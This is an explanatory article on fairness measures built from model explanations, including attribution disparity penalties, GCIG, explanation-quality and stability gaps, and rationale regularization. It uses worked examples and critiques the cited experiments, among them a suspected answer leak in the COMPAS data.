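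Now take only the patients who are sick. The score gap for women is the average score of sick women minus the average score of all sick patients. The attribution gap for a feature is the same difference, calculated from that feature's contributions instead of the scores. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the constant is the same for everyone, so

score gap = attribution gap₁ + attribution gap₂ + … + attribution gap_D

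The score gap can't be larger than the attribution disparity, which here is the sum of the sizes of the attribution gaps. So if every attribution gap is zero, the score gap is also zero. The same holds for well patients.

The penalty compares sick men with sick women and well men with well women, so it targets equal error rates rather than demographic parity. More of the men in the clinic are sick, so an accurate model should give men higher scores overall, and the penalty doesn't increase when it does.

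The result also applies to the clinic's score. Chest pain is worth 10 points, and 80% of sick men have it but only 50% of sick women, so it contributes an average of 8 points for sick men and 5 for sick women. This 3-point difference causes the extra missed diagnoses, and penalizing it would push the model to rely less on chest pain. Whether this helps the women depends on whether another symptom identifies them.

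Researchers had divided fairness gaps among features before Özbulak's team did. According to *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023), a 2020 workshop paper by Scott Lundberg compared groups' average SHAP values. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) gives each feature a share of the demographic parity gap. Özbulak's team add the condition on the true label, a measure of how much the attribution gaps cancel out, and the training penalty.

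### Equal scores with opposite reasons

The converse is false. Suppose the sick patients form two groups of equal size, and the model has two features and no constant term.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, average contribution | +2 | −1 | 1 |
| Group B, average contribution | −1 | +2 | 1 |
| Everyone | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
| Group A minus everyone | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

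The score gap is 0 but the attribution disparity is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. Özbulak and colleagues measure this effect with the cancellation ratio:

C = 1 − (size of the score gap / attribution disparity)

Here the ratio is 1 − 0/3 = 1, so the differences in reasons cancel completely when the model adds up the contributions. If group A's gaps were +1.5 and −0.5, the score gap would be 1, the disparity 2 and the ratio 0.5. If the groups differed on only one feature, the ratio would be 0 no matter how large the difference. A low ratio therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is fair, and an auditor should interpret it only alongside the score gap and the disparity.

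Something like this happens with real data. Mougan's team trained models on US census records, then trained a second model to guess people's racial group, once from the predictions and once from the SHAP explanations. For a model that predicts long commutes, guesses about whether a person was Asian or Black scored 0.502 from the predictions and 0.677 from the explanations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The explanations therefore contained a good deal of information about group membership that was almost absent from the predictions.

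One good reason to check for cancellation even when the groups' average scores are equal is that the balance may not last. Suppose a new scanner halves the contribution of feature 2 for everyone in the table. Group A's average score rises to 1.5 and group B's falls to 0. If the groups had matching contributions, both scores would have changed by the same amount. None of these experiments tests what happens after such a change.

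The ratio also depends on how a network arranges its calculations. Attribution disparity describes only the final layer, but most of the computation happens in the encoder. Suppose a second network adds the two features together inside its encoder and passes only the total to the final layer. Every patient gets the same score as before, but there is now a single contribution, which averages 1 in both groups, so the attribution disparity drops from 3 to 0. Training against attribution disparity could have the same effect, moving the cancellation into the encoder without removing it.

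### Equal averages with unequal decisions

Decisions help or harm patients, and equal average scores don't guarantee equal decisions. Suppose every sick patient in one group scores 1, while in the other group half score −1 and half score 3. Both groups average 1. With a cut-off of 0, the model identifies every sick patient in the first group but only half in the second, an equal opportunity gap of 0.50. If the model has one feature and no constant, the feature's contribution equals the score, so the average reasons are equal too.

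Developers use average scores anyway, because a yes-or-no decision jumps at the cut-off and so provides no useful gradient for training. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) calls this substitution a linear relaxation. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg, 2020) examined many such substitutes and found that a model can satisfy one and still be "surprisingly unfair". *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) similarly points out that equal average predictions are necessary but not sufficient for demographic parity.

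Mougan and colleagues prove that if the attributions have the same distribution in both groups, not just the same averages, then the scores do too, because each score is the sum of its attributions plus a constant. Pass rates are therefore equal at every cut-off. If the condition holds separately among the sick and among the well, error rates are equal too.

But checking one feature at a time isn't enough. In a counterexample from the same paper, the score is one coin toss minus another, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0. People whose two coins match form one group, and people whose coins differ form the other. Each coin comes up heads half the time in both groups, so the distribution of each feature's attributions is the same across groups. But everyone in the first group scores 0, while people in the second score 1 or −1. With a cut-off of 0.5, nobody in the first group passes and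 half of the second group does.

Mougan's team call their condition "equal treatment", which is confusing because the clinic would fail it despite applying a single rule to everyone. More men than women have chest pain, so the attributions differ between the groups. The condition is a demanding kind of outcome fairness, defined in terms of explanations.

Another way around the problem is to divide the error rates themselves among the features. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) calculates a rate, such as the share of true cases found, with different sets of features included, which gives each feature a signed share of the actual gap between the groups. The paper also shows why the signs matter to the people affected. If a high income raises everyone's chance of acceptance but raises men's more, reducing its role narrows the gap by accepting fewer of both men and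 women. If marital status helps men and hurts women, reducing its role narrows the gap by accepting more women and fewer men. An attribution penalty treats these two changes as equally good.

According to most versions of the method, age and working hours counted against women in census income data while marital status counted against men, so these effects partly offset each other in the overall gap. The paper uses the method to diagnose a model and does not retrain one.

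### Skin lesions and glaucoma

Giving groups the same reasons on average therefore doesn't guarantee equal error rates, but it might still help. Özbulak's team tested this on two tasks. In the first, the network distinguishes malignant skin lesions from benign ones, and the groups are men and women. In the second, it detects glaucoma from maps of the thickness of the retina's nerve layer, and the groups are Asian, Black and White patients.

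The team took three existing penalties that aim at equalized odds through the model's outputs, called MeanEodd, Fairret and DiffEodd. They trained models with each one alone and then with the attribution penalty added:

L = L_BCE + λ_out × L_out + λ_attr × L_attr

L_BCE is the usual penalty for wrong predictions and L_out is the output penalty. L_attr is the attribution disparity, averaged over every combination of group and true label and divided by the number of features. Each λ sets the strength of its penalty.

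The team trained 960 models in total. One of their comparisons covers each method's full range of penalty settings. Each setting gives a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy among the sick and among the well) and an equalized odds gap. The team kept the settings that no other setting beat on both measures, then calculated the area these settings cover on a graph. A larger area means better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. Adding the attribution penalty enlarged the area in all six comparisons, by 1.5% to 10.6%, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase was above zero in each.

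For each method, the other comparison uses the single setting and cut-off with the smallest equalized odds gap among those whose balanced accuracy is no more than one point below the best that ordinary training achieved. Each arrow in the table runs from the result with the output penalty alone to the result with both penalties. The last column is calculated from the two before it, and is approximate because the published figures are averages over several runs.

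| Task and output penalty | Equalized odds gap (points) | Attribution disparity | Cancellation ratio | Implied average score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, MeanEodd | 5.52 → 4.20 | 0.427 → 0.178 | 0.735 → 0.347 | 0.113 → 0.116 |
| Skin, Fairret | 5.90 → 3.79 | 0.457 → 0.263 | 0.631 → 0.446 | 0.169 → 0.146 |
| Skin, DiffEodd | 5.99 → 3.67 | 0.376 → 0.216 | 0.775 → 0.440 | 0.085 → 0.121 |
| Glaucoma, MeanEodd | 8.30 → 6.09 | 0.298 → 0.054 | 0.732 → 0.460 | 0.080 → 0.029 |
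| Glaucoma, Fairret | 8.34 → 7.17 | 0.292 → 0.098 | 0.680 → 0.291 | 0.093 → 0.069 |
| Glaucoma, DiffEodd | 7.20 → 6.55 | 0.266 → 0.049 | 0.825 → 0.438 | 0.047 → 0.028 |

The equalized odds gap was 9.0% to 38.7% smaller with the added penalty, and balanced accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. Taken at face value, this is the best evidence so far that giving groups more similar reasons also makes their error rates more similar.

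But the comparison favored the combined methods, because the team tried more settings for them. Each output penalty was tested at five strengths, while each combined method was tested at 25 settings, pairing all five strengths of one penalty with all five of the other. The team then picked the best settings using the test data. If all the settings were equally good and differed only by independent random noise of one percentage point, the best of 25 would still beat the best of 5 by about 0.8 points on average. The actual improvements ran from 0.65 to 2.32 points, so luck could account for the smallest. It could account for the largest only if the noise were about three times as big.

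The confidence intervals don't remove this advantage. Özbulak and colleagues calculated them by resampling the test data 10,000 times, each time comparing 25 settings of one method with 5 of the other. All six intervals extend further above the measured improvement than below it, as one would expect if extra noise favours the method with more settings. They reasonably present the operating points as what each method can attain, but a hospital would have to choose its setting before seeing the test results.

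The derivation implies that similar reasons should lead to similar average scores, but the last column of the table only partly supports this. The average score gap shrank on the glaucoma data. On the skin data, it barely moved for MeanEodd, shrank a little for Fairret and grew for DiffEodd, the row where error rates improved most. Scores have no fixed scale, so small changes in the gap mean little. Still, the improvement on skin lesions probably had another cause, such as a change in the spread of scores or a luckier choice of cut-off.

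The tables give no result for the attribution penalty alone, although the paper describes this version as a direct test of the combined method and the team seem to have run it. Ordinary training takes one setting, the three output penalties take 15, and the combined methods take 75. At ten runs per setting, that makes 910 models, 50 short of the paper's total. Testing the attribution penalty alone at five strengths would take exactly 50 models. A fair test would report these models, give the output penalties 25 strengths each to match the combined methods, and choose every setting on separate validation data.

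### One person against two baselines

For a simple model, Popoola and Sheppard's Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients (GCIG) measures nearly the same thing, though it looks quite different. It explains the model's prediction for one person relative to two baselines.

Each baseline is the average profile of people in one group who share the person's true label. For a borrower who repaid, the two baselines are the average man who repaid and the average woman who repaid. The method scales the two sets of attributions to the same overall length, and the explanation disparity is the average distance between them. Training takes about 8 to 16 times as long because each explanation needs the gradient at 8 to 16 points along the line from the baseline.

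Suppose a lender's score is income plus savings, both in thousands of dollars. Among people who repaid, the average man has an income of 60 and savings of 10, and the average woman has 50 and 10. An applicant with an income of 70 and savings of 20 gets these attributions before scaling:

| | Income | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the average man | +10 | +10 | 20 |
| From the average woman | +20 | +10 | 30 |
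| Difference | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The applicant's own income and savings have no effect on the bottom row. For any linear model, each feature's difference is its weight times the difference between the two averages:

w × (x − women's average) − w × (x − men's average) = w × (men's average − women's average)

These differences, summed over all features, equal the average score gap between men and women who repaid, which here is 70 − 60 = 10. They differ from the attribution gaps of Özbulak and colleagues only in comparing the groups with each other instead of with everyone.

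This lender values a dollar of income the same way for every applicant, but GCIG still flags it. Even after scaling, the two sets of attributions are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.89, 0.45), which are 0.32 apart. The lender could reduce the distance to zero by ignoring income, but it would lose a useful predictor. Popoola and Sheppard describe a high GCIG value as a sign of group-dependent reasoning, but in this example it results from men and women earning different amounts.

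Scaling also weakens the measure's link to outcomes. If the lender used income alone, the applicant's attributions would be 10 and 20, and both would scale to 1. The measured disparity for this applicant would be zero, even though the average scores of men and women who repaid differ by 10. So the scaled measure can miss a difference in average scores, and it can also flag a lender that applies one rule to everyone.

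With a nonlinear model, the unscaled differences add up to the gap between the model's scores for the two groups' average profiles, which doesn't necessarily equal the gap between the groups' average scores. An average profile may also match no real person, since it can describe someone as 60% married.

### What happened to error rates

The full training method, FAIRX, minimises

L = L_pred + λ_ig × L_GCIG + λ_fair × L_fair

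where L_pred penalises wrong predictions, L_GCIG is the explanation disparity and L_fair penalises unequal outcomes. In their survey of the field, Popoola and Sheppard present this as an advance on measures such as EDiff, which they say researchers apply only after training. That undersells the earlier work, since Germino and colleagues train on EDiff directly.

Popoola and Sheppard compared FAIRX with an ordinary network and five other methods on four datasets. They define the equalized odds gap as the sum of the differences in true positive and false positive rates, which is twice the average that Wang and colleagues use. The arrows run from the ordinary network's results to FAIRX's.

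| Dataset | Explanation disparity | Equalized odds gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.191 → 0.054 | 0.142 → 0.141 | 0.669 → 0.676 |
| German Credit | 0.190 → 0.066 | 0.333 → 0.120 | 0.830 → 0.833 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.169 → 0.057 | 0.076 → 0.062 | 0.538 → 0.534 |
| COMPAS | 0.193 → 0.034 | 0.023 → 0.023 | 0.967 → 0.967 |

The clearest case is the Adult dataset, where explanation disparity fell by 72% but the gap in error rates did not change, even though the loss also penalised unequal outcomes. On the same data, a method that only limits the gap cut the equalized odds gap to 0.061, while explanation disparity rose to 0.245 and F1 fell to 0.627. At least on this dataset, limiting the gap directly did more to equalise error rates than the explanation-based method did.

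FAIRX had the smallest gap of all the methods on German Credit, but it is hard to say why. The outcome penalty may have narrowed the gap. FAIRX may also have narrowed it partly by refusing fewer people, since its F1 of 0.833 is only just above the 0.8235 that comes from approving everyone. Popoola and Sheppard don't report the approval rates that would show whether it did. The dataset is also small, and the gap varied a lot between test runs (a standard deviation of 0.125 for the ordinary network and 0.088 for FAIRX).

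Across 140 models (seven methods, four datasets and five test runs), the correlation between explanation disparity and the equalized odds gap was r = 0.244, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. Within single datasets, the correlation was 0.383 on German Credit, 0.263 on Bank Marketing, −0.018 on Adult and −0.117 on COMPAS, and only the German Credit result was statistically significant. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that equal error rates don't guarantee similar explanations. These correlations are just as little reason to expect similar explanations to bring equal error rates.

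A correlation across finished models can't show what changing the explanations would do. That would take an experiment that applies the explanation penalty on its own. Popoola and Sheppard ran one, but only on COMPAS, where the results have a serious problem.

### A leaked answer in COMPAS

An F1 of 0.967 is implausibly high for these data. Most methods correctly predict whether a defendant will reoffend about two-thirds of the time. The networks Wang and colleagues trained reached about 68% accuracy. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) reports 66.3% to 67.1% for three standard methods, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports 69%. The COMPAS tool's own scores are about 65% accurate.

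The likely explanation is that the network's inputs included the answer. ProPublica, the news organisation that published the data in 2016, included two columns on reoffending. One records whether a person reoffended within two years, which is what models are usually trained to predict. The other records whether the person reoffended at any time before data collection ended. The *COMPAS Dataset* page of mlr3fairness, a software package, lists both columns in a version with 6,172 people, the same number that Popoola and Sheppard used. If a developer trains a model to predict the two-year column and forgets to delete the other, the model can copy its answers from that other column.

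The size of the resulting error is easy to work out. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, counts how the columns overlap in the larger file of 7,214 people. All 3,251 people who reoffended within two years also appear as reoffenders in the other column, along with 220 who reoffended later. A model that copied that column would find every true case and raise 220 false alarms:

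F1 = 2 × 3,251 / (2 × 3,251 + 220) = 0.967

That matches the reported figure to three decimal places, although the smaller file might give a slightly different one. Copying would also explain why five of the seven methods have exactly the same F1 and equalized odds gap. A copied answer misses nobody in either group, so the gap can come only from the few false alarms. Popoola and Sheppard do not list their input columns, so this is an inference, but it is hard to think of another way to get these numbers.

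*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) warns about redundant columns in the official release and a separate leak that Barenstein discovered. ProPublica meant to include only people it could follow for two years. It dropped people screened too late for that if they had not reoffended, but kept 998 who had. This raised the reoffending rate in the file from 36.2% to 45.1%, and everyone in the file with a late screening date is a reoffender. For the COMPAS tool's own scores, correcting the mistake hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates. The mistake should therefore affect results on equalized odds less than results that depend on how many people reoffend.

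The experiment with separate penalties used the same COMPAS task, and its F1 is even higher:

| Training | F1 | Equalized odds gap | Explanation disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.974 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| With the outcome penalty | 0.974 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| With the explanation penalty | 0.974 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| With both | 0.974 | 0.017 | 0.023 |

Popoola and Sheppard take this as evidence that the two penalties work best together, since explanation disparity fell by 24% with both and by only 6% with the explanation penalty alone. But the ordinary network's explanation disparity is 0.030 here and 0.193 in the main results on the same dataset, a difference more than twenty times as large as the improvement from using both penalties. The equalized odds gap is identical in all four rows, as it would be if the network were copying the answer, regardless of the penalties. Testing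 whether GCIG makes error rates more equal would require repeating this experiment on Adult or German Credit, or on COMPAS with the second column removed.

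## Giving groups explanations of equal quality

Penalties on attributions compare the content of the explanations for different people's outcomes. But men and women with different symptoms should get different explanations, so someone has to decide which differences are unfair. Some researchers avoid that decision by comparing only how good the explanations are. The explanation quality gap is the difference between groups in the share of explanations judged good, or in how well explanations match the model. Closing it would make women's explanations as accurate as men's, regardless of the reasons they contain or the decisions they explain.

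### Faithful explanations of an unfair model

Suppose a lender gives points for income and savings, deducts 10 points from every woman's score, and approves anyone with at least 50 points left. It sends each applicant the full calculation, including any deduction. These explanations are perfectly faithful for both sexes, so the gap in explanation quality is zero, but the lender still discriminates against women. An auditor could easily catch this, but the explanations don't change any of the lender's decisions.

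Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove a related result about surrogates, which are simple models that imitate a complicated one so that people can understand it. Call a surrogate's approval rate for a group, minus the original model's, its mean error for that group. If every gap is men minus women, then

surrogate's parity gap = model's parity gap + (mean error for men − mean error for women)

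Suppose the model approves 60% of men and 40% of women. A surrogate that approves 58% of men and 38% of women has the same mean error for both groups, so it shows the model's full 20-point gap.

A surrogate can be equally accurate for both groups and still have a different mean error for each, though. Another surrogate might disagree with the model about 10% of the men, all of whom the model approves, and 10% of the women, all of whom the model rejects. Its accuracy is 90% for each group, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would find no quality gap. But it approves 50% of each group, which completely hides the model's discrimination.

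### Fidelity gaps

Balagopalan's team measured fidelity, which is how well an explanation reproduces the model's predictions, on four tasks. For each task they trained a logistic regression and a neural network on data that left out people's group membership, then explained both models with four methods. SHAP and LIME explain one prediction at a time, and LIME does this by fitting a small linear model to the original model's behaviour near one person. The other two methods build a surrogate for the whole model, one using a small decision tree and the other an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature.

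The table gives the average difference in fidelity between groups, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Task and groups | LIME, logistic regression | LIME, neural network | Additive model, neural network | Decision tree, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (sex) | 2.4 | 20.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam (race) | 1.5 | 12.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care (sex) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
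| Reoffending (race) | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

The paper's introduction reports gaps between groups of up to 7%, but two of the LIME results are well above that. On the bar exam task, LIME's fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the overall average. The worst-served group was not always the minority. SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, because its attributions add up to the prediction by design. Gaps appeared when the team limited it to a few features.

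These fidelity gaps did not correspond closely to unfair outcomes. The logistic regression for intensive care had a demographic parity gap of only 1 point, but the decision tree was 8.1 points more faithful to its ranking of patients for one sex than for the other. Retraining the bar exam network to be fairer cut its parity gap from 14 to 9 points. The tree's fidelity gap fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points when measured by accuracy, but rose from 5.8 to 7.0 when measured by ranking.

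The team also narrowed some gaps by retraining the explainer. A version of LIME that gave more weight to its errors did better on three of the four tasks when explaining the neural network. Retraining the explainer leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so it can affect outcomes only through the people who read the explanations.

*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods on three datasets. Gaps were more likely when the model was complex and nonlinear, and they were most prominent in fidelity and in sparsity, a measure of how easy an explanation is to understand. SHAP was among the methods most prone to gaps. Balagopalan's team found gaps of zero for SHAP, but they tested something different. One of Dai's tests adds noise to the features that an explanation ranks as unimportant and measures how much the prediction changes.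 SHAP's attributions can add up exactly to the prediction and still fail this test.

Later work has looked at whether the two kinds of fairness improve together. *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (2023) tested how training text classifiers for fairness affects their explanations, and how training them for better explanations affects their fairness. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, cite it as evidence that fairness and explanations do not necessarily improve together. Popoola and Sheppard point out in their survey that no existing measure covers whether people in every group can understand their explanations and act on them.

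### Counting the good explanations

*Fairness and Explainability* (Zhao, Wang and Derr, 2022) presents a training method to narrow the gap in explanation quality between groups. To score an explanation, the researchers set its highest-ranked feature to zero and check how the model's prediction changes. If a right prediction becomes wrong, the feature mattered and the explanation scores 1. It scores 0 if nothing changes and −1 if a wrong prediction becomes right. Explanations in the top K% count as high quality.

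Ratio-based explanation fairness, or ΔREF, is the difference between groups in the share of people with high-quality explanations. Value-based explanation fairness, or ΔVEF, is the difference between groups in the average score of those high-quality explanations. Zero is best for both. Researchers have since used ΔREF on models that answer questions about images.

A problem with this scoring is that it depends on whether the model's prediction was right. In the clinic, the model correctly flags 32 sick men and 10 sick women, all because of chest pain. Hiding chest pain turns these 42 flags into misses, so these patients' explanations score 1. Nobody else's does, because a missed patient stays missed and a false alarm becomes a correct answer. If K is 21%, the high-quality explanations are exactly these 42 out of 200. ΔREF is then 0.32 − 0.10 = 0.22, although the explanations are exact for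 every patient. ΔREF can therefore change with a model's hits and misses while its explanations stay equally faithful.

The training method, the Comprehensive Fairness Algorithm (CFA), doesn't penalise ΔREF or ΔVEF directly. It works on the network's hidden representation, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its decision, and minimises

L = L_u + λ × (D + D_masked)

L_u is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. D is the distance between the two groups' hidden representations, comparing only people with the same true label. D_masked is the same distance after masking each person's most important feature.

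Penalising D alone can equalise outcomes. If sick men and sick women had identical distributions of hidden representations, the final layer would classify the same share of each as sick. Zhao and colleagues also use D as their penalty for outcome bias, and they note that the explanation penalty includes it. The method's design is therefore enough to explain their finding that reducing bias in explanations also reduces bias in predictions.

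These are the results for an ordinary network and then for CFA, in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset and groups | ΔREF | ΔVEF | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (sex) | 4.5 → 10.0 | 8.9 → 12.9 | 39.8 → 7.2 | 31.4 → 4.6 |
| Recidivism (race) | 4.5 → 2.0 | 2.1 → 2.7 | 6.1 → 1.2 | 3.2 → 1.1 |
| Portuguese grades (sex) | 8.7 → 4.7 | 4.4 → 4.7 | 2.1 → 1.0 | 32.4 → 27.7 |
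| Maths grades (sex) | 9.6 → 6.1 | 4.2 → 4.0 | 2.1 → 4.6 | 16.9 → 6.2 |

The equal opportunity gap shrank on all four datasets, but the explanation gaps did not always shrink with it. On German Credit, both explanation gaps grew even though outcomes became much more equal. On the maths data, both explanation gaps shrank while the parity gap doubled.

On German Credit, the outcome gaps may have narrowed partly because CFA approves nearly everyone. Given that 70% of the labels are positive, the paper's accuracy and F1 imply that the ordinary network approved roughly 57% of applicants and the CFA network roughly 89%.

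Zhao and colleagues never train without D_masked on these four datasets, so the contribution of the explanation half of the penalty is unknown. The closest test is an extra experiment on graph neural networks, which learn from links between people as well as from their records. There the team describe adding only D to two existing methods, and both the outcome gaps and the explanation gaps shrank. If anything, that suggests an outcome penalty can even out explanation quality, at least as they measure it.

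### Measuring how far explanations move

Two newer measures test the stability of explanations instead of scoring the prediction. If a tiny change in someone's income rearranges the reasons for a decision, the explanation isn't much use to them. In *GESD*, Popoola and Sheppard average each person's SHAP and LIME attributions. They then add a little noise to the person's record, replace some features with a standard value such as the average, and explain the prediction again. Suppose the attribution for income goes from +3 to +2 and the one for debt from −1 to −1.5. The explanation has moved by 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so its stability is 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.4. An explanation that doesn't move scores 1. Group-level Explanation Stability Disparity (GESD) is the difference between two groups' average stability, or the variance of the averages when there are more than two groups.

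Two groups can get different stability scores even when the explanations exactly describe a single rule. Suppose the test uses only SHAP and replaces chest pain in the clinic's records with its average value. The attribution for chest pain then becomes zero, changing by 7.4 for patients who have it and by 2.6 for those who don't. More men have chest pain, so average stability is 0.22 for men and 0.26 for women, and GESD is 0.04. Women get the more stable explanations, but the model misses their illness more often.

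The first results are consistent with this. On German Credit, reweighing, which gives some training examples more influence than others, tied for the lowest GESD of four methods (0.01) but had the largest parity gap (0.24) and equalized odds gap (0.27). Adversarial debiasing had the smallest equalized odds gap (0.13) and the highest GESD (0.05). But this comparison can't show how either method affected stability, because it didn't include an ordinary model. Reweighing also used logistic regression, while adversarial debiasing used a neural network, whose explanations tend to be less stable anyway.

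Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, fix both problems by using the same network throughout and including an untreated version. Their measure, Multi-category Explanation Stability Disparity (MESD), also compares intersections of groups, such as Black women. It averages stability separately for each true label and pulls small groups' averages towards the average for everyone with that label. Then it counts only the differences that involve the least stable groups. Adjusting the small groups' averages reduces noise but can hide a real problem. On the Recidivism data, the smallest group's stability was 0.65 before this adjustment, against 0.72 to 0.75 for the others.

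Here are the results for the Adult census data, with eight intersectional groups. The parity gap is the largest gap between any two groups. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Training method | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | MESD | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.305 | 0.772 | 0.0012 | 0.900 |
| Reweighing | 0.165 | 0.715 | 0.0013 | 0.886 |
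| Adversarial debiasing | 0.245 | 0.637 | 0.0016 | 0.889 |
| Parity constraint | 0.064 | 0.735 | 0.0043 | 0.669 |
| UEF | 0.127 | 0.526 | 0.0006 | 0.906 |

Reweighing nearly halved the parity gap and left MESD almost unchanged, while the parity constraint nearly closed the gap but more than tripled MESD. On German Credit, the same constraint cut the parity gap from 0.315 to 0.146 and raised MESD from 0.0006 to 0.0015. It also made the model much worse at ranking people, so explanation stability may have become less even across groups because the model got worse, rather than because it got fairer. All of these changes in MESD are small, since the score could in principle reach 1.

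The Recidivism results are too noisy to be useful, since the ordinary model's MESD of 0.0156 has a standard deviation of 0.0293. The paper's text describes the parity constraint as producing good outcomes but poor explanations on this dataset, with the lowest equalized odds gap. In the paper's table, however, its gap of 0.350 is the highest.

UEF, Popoola and Sheppard's own method, looks better on every column except parity. It searches settings such as the learning rate and the decision threshold for models that do well on AUC, parity and MESD at once. Because UEF selects for parity directly, its fairer outcomes are no evidence that equally stable explanations across groups produce them. The candidates it found for German Credit suggest a conflict between reducing the parity gap and reducing MESD. Among the models picked by different weightings of the three goals, the one with the smallest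 parity gap (about 0.02) had the highest MESD (about 0.0007), and the one with the largest parity gap (about 0.11) had the lowest (about 0.0001).

Popoola and Sheppard also warn that stable explanations don't guarantee that the model itself reasons consistently, because SHAP and LIME only approximate what it does.

### Matching the words that people mark

In content moderation, a good explanation can also mean one that people agree with. HateXplain is a collection of 20,148 social media posts that annotators labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, marking the words behind their decisions as the human rationale. Talukdar and colleagues score how well a model's attributions match the marked words, where 1 is a perfect match, and average the scores for posts about each of eight groups, including women, Jewish people and refugees. Their explanation gap is the difference between the highest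 and lowest average. This gap measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the annotators' reasons may not be the model's.

Their training method adds two terms to the usual loss:

L = L_task + 0.2 × L_rat + 0.5 × L_adv

L_rat, the rationale regularization term, penalises the model for failing to predict which words the annotators marked. L_adv is a form of adversarial debiasing, in which the second network predicts from the model's hidden representation which group a post is about. Neither term compares explanation quality between groups, so any narrowing of the gap is indirect.

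The team tested each term separately:

| Training | Accuracy | Match with marked words | Gap, Integrated Gradients | Gap, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 74.8% | 0.55 | 0.058 | 0.049 |
| With rationale regularization | 75.6% | 0.58 | 0.052 | 0.043 |
| With the adversarial term | 75.9% | 0.56 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| With both | 76.3% | 0.59 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

Rationale regularization improved explanations for all groups but barely narrowed the gap between them. Most of the narrowing came from the adversarial term, which researchers normally use to make predictions fairer. These differences warrant some caution because the team used a single random seed and some of the paper's tables are inconsistent with each other. For BERT, an older language model, the group averages range from 0.47 to 0.58, a gap of 0.11, but the paper reports a gap of 0.08.

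Talukdar and colleagues report accuracy and F1 for all posts together, with no error rates by target group, so it is unknown whether classification became fairer along with the explanations. The model could highlight the right words equally well in posts about refugees and posts about women, and still miss far more of the hate aimed at refugees. Talukdar and colleagues conclude that fair predictions and fair explanations are separate goals, partly because a more accurate model still had an explanation gap. But higher overall accuracy doesn't mean that predictions are fairer. Error rates for each target group, from the same four models, would show whether predictions became fairer too.

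## Steering which features a model uses

Suppose a content filter marks harmless comments as hateful because they mention Muslims. A better explanation would reveal the problem but not fix it. The developer could instead train the filter to rely less on the word "Muslim". A hospital could train its model to rely more on the signs that doctors trust. Both interventions change how much a model relies on particular features, without comparing explanations between groups.

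### Penalising reliance on protected features

The developer first lists the protected features, which might be the "sex" column in loan records or words such as "Muslim" and "Christian" in comments. An attribution method then measures how much each listed feature contributes to each prediction. Training adds the size of these contributions to the usual loss:

L = L_task + α × L_debias

L_task penalises wrong predictions, L_debias is the average size of the attributions to protected features, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If "Muslim" contributes +0.3 to a comment's score and "Christian" contributes −0.1, the average size is 0.2. With an α of 0.5, the penalty adds 0.1 to the loss.

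A penalty on attribution to a protected feature is only as reliable as the attributions, because a model can show low attribution to the feature while still depending on it.

Even if the model really stops using the feature, proxies can keep outcomes unequal. Suppose a lender used to score applicants by their income and add 10 points for men. Men and women are equally numerous and have the same incomes, so men scored 10 points higher on average. The lender then trains a model to copy these scores without using sex, but the records also show that 80% of the men and 20% of the women work in construction, regardless of income. The model can therefore still favor men on average by giving construction workers higher scores.

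Since 80% of construction workers are men, construction workers' average bonus in the old scores was 8 points, and everyone else's was 2. The best-fitting model will reproduce those averages, so men now get an average bonus of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 points and women get 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2. The attribution for sex is zero, but a gap of 3.6 points remains. With more proxies, the gap could return to nearly 10.

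### Editing the training data

In *FairSHAP*, Bian (2025) tested deleting the protected attribute and proposed another remedy that uses SHAP to edit the training data. The table shows two of the seven comparisons, averaged over five test runs. "Effect of flipping" is the average change in the prediction when only the protected attribute changes.

| Data and method | Effect of flipping | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
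|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex), ordinary | 0.032 | 0.181 | 0.074 |
| Adult, sex deleted | none | 0.177 | 0.068 |
| Adult, Correlation Remover | 0.000 | 0.182 | 0.096 |
| Adult, FairSHAP | 0.027 | 0.156 | 0.039 |
| COMPAS (race), ordinary | 0.100 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| COMPAS, race deleted | none | 0.207 | 0.202 |
| COMPAS, Correlation Remover | 0.042 | 0.150 | 0.162 |
| COMPAS, FairSHAP | 0.084 | 0.134 | 0.157 |

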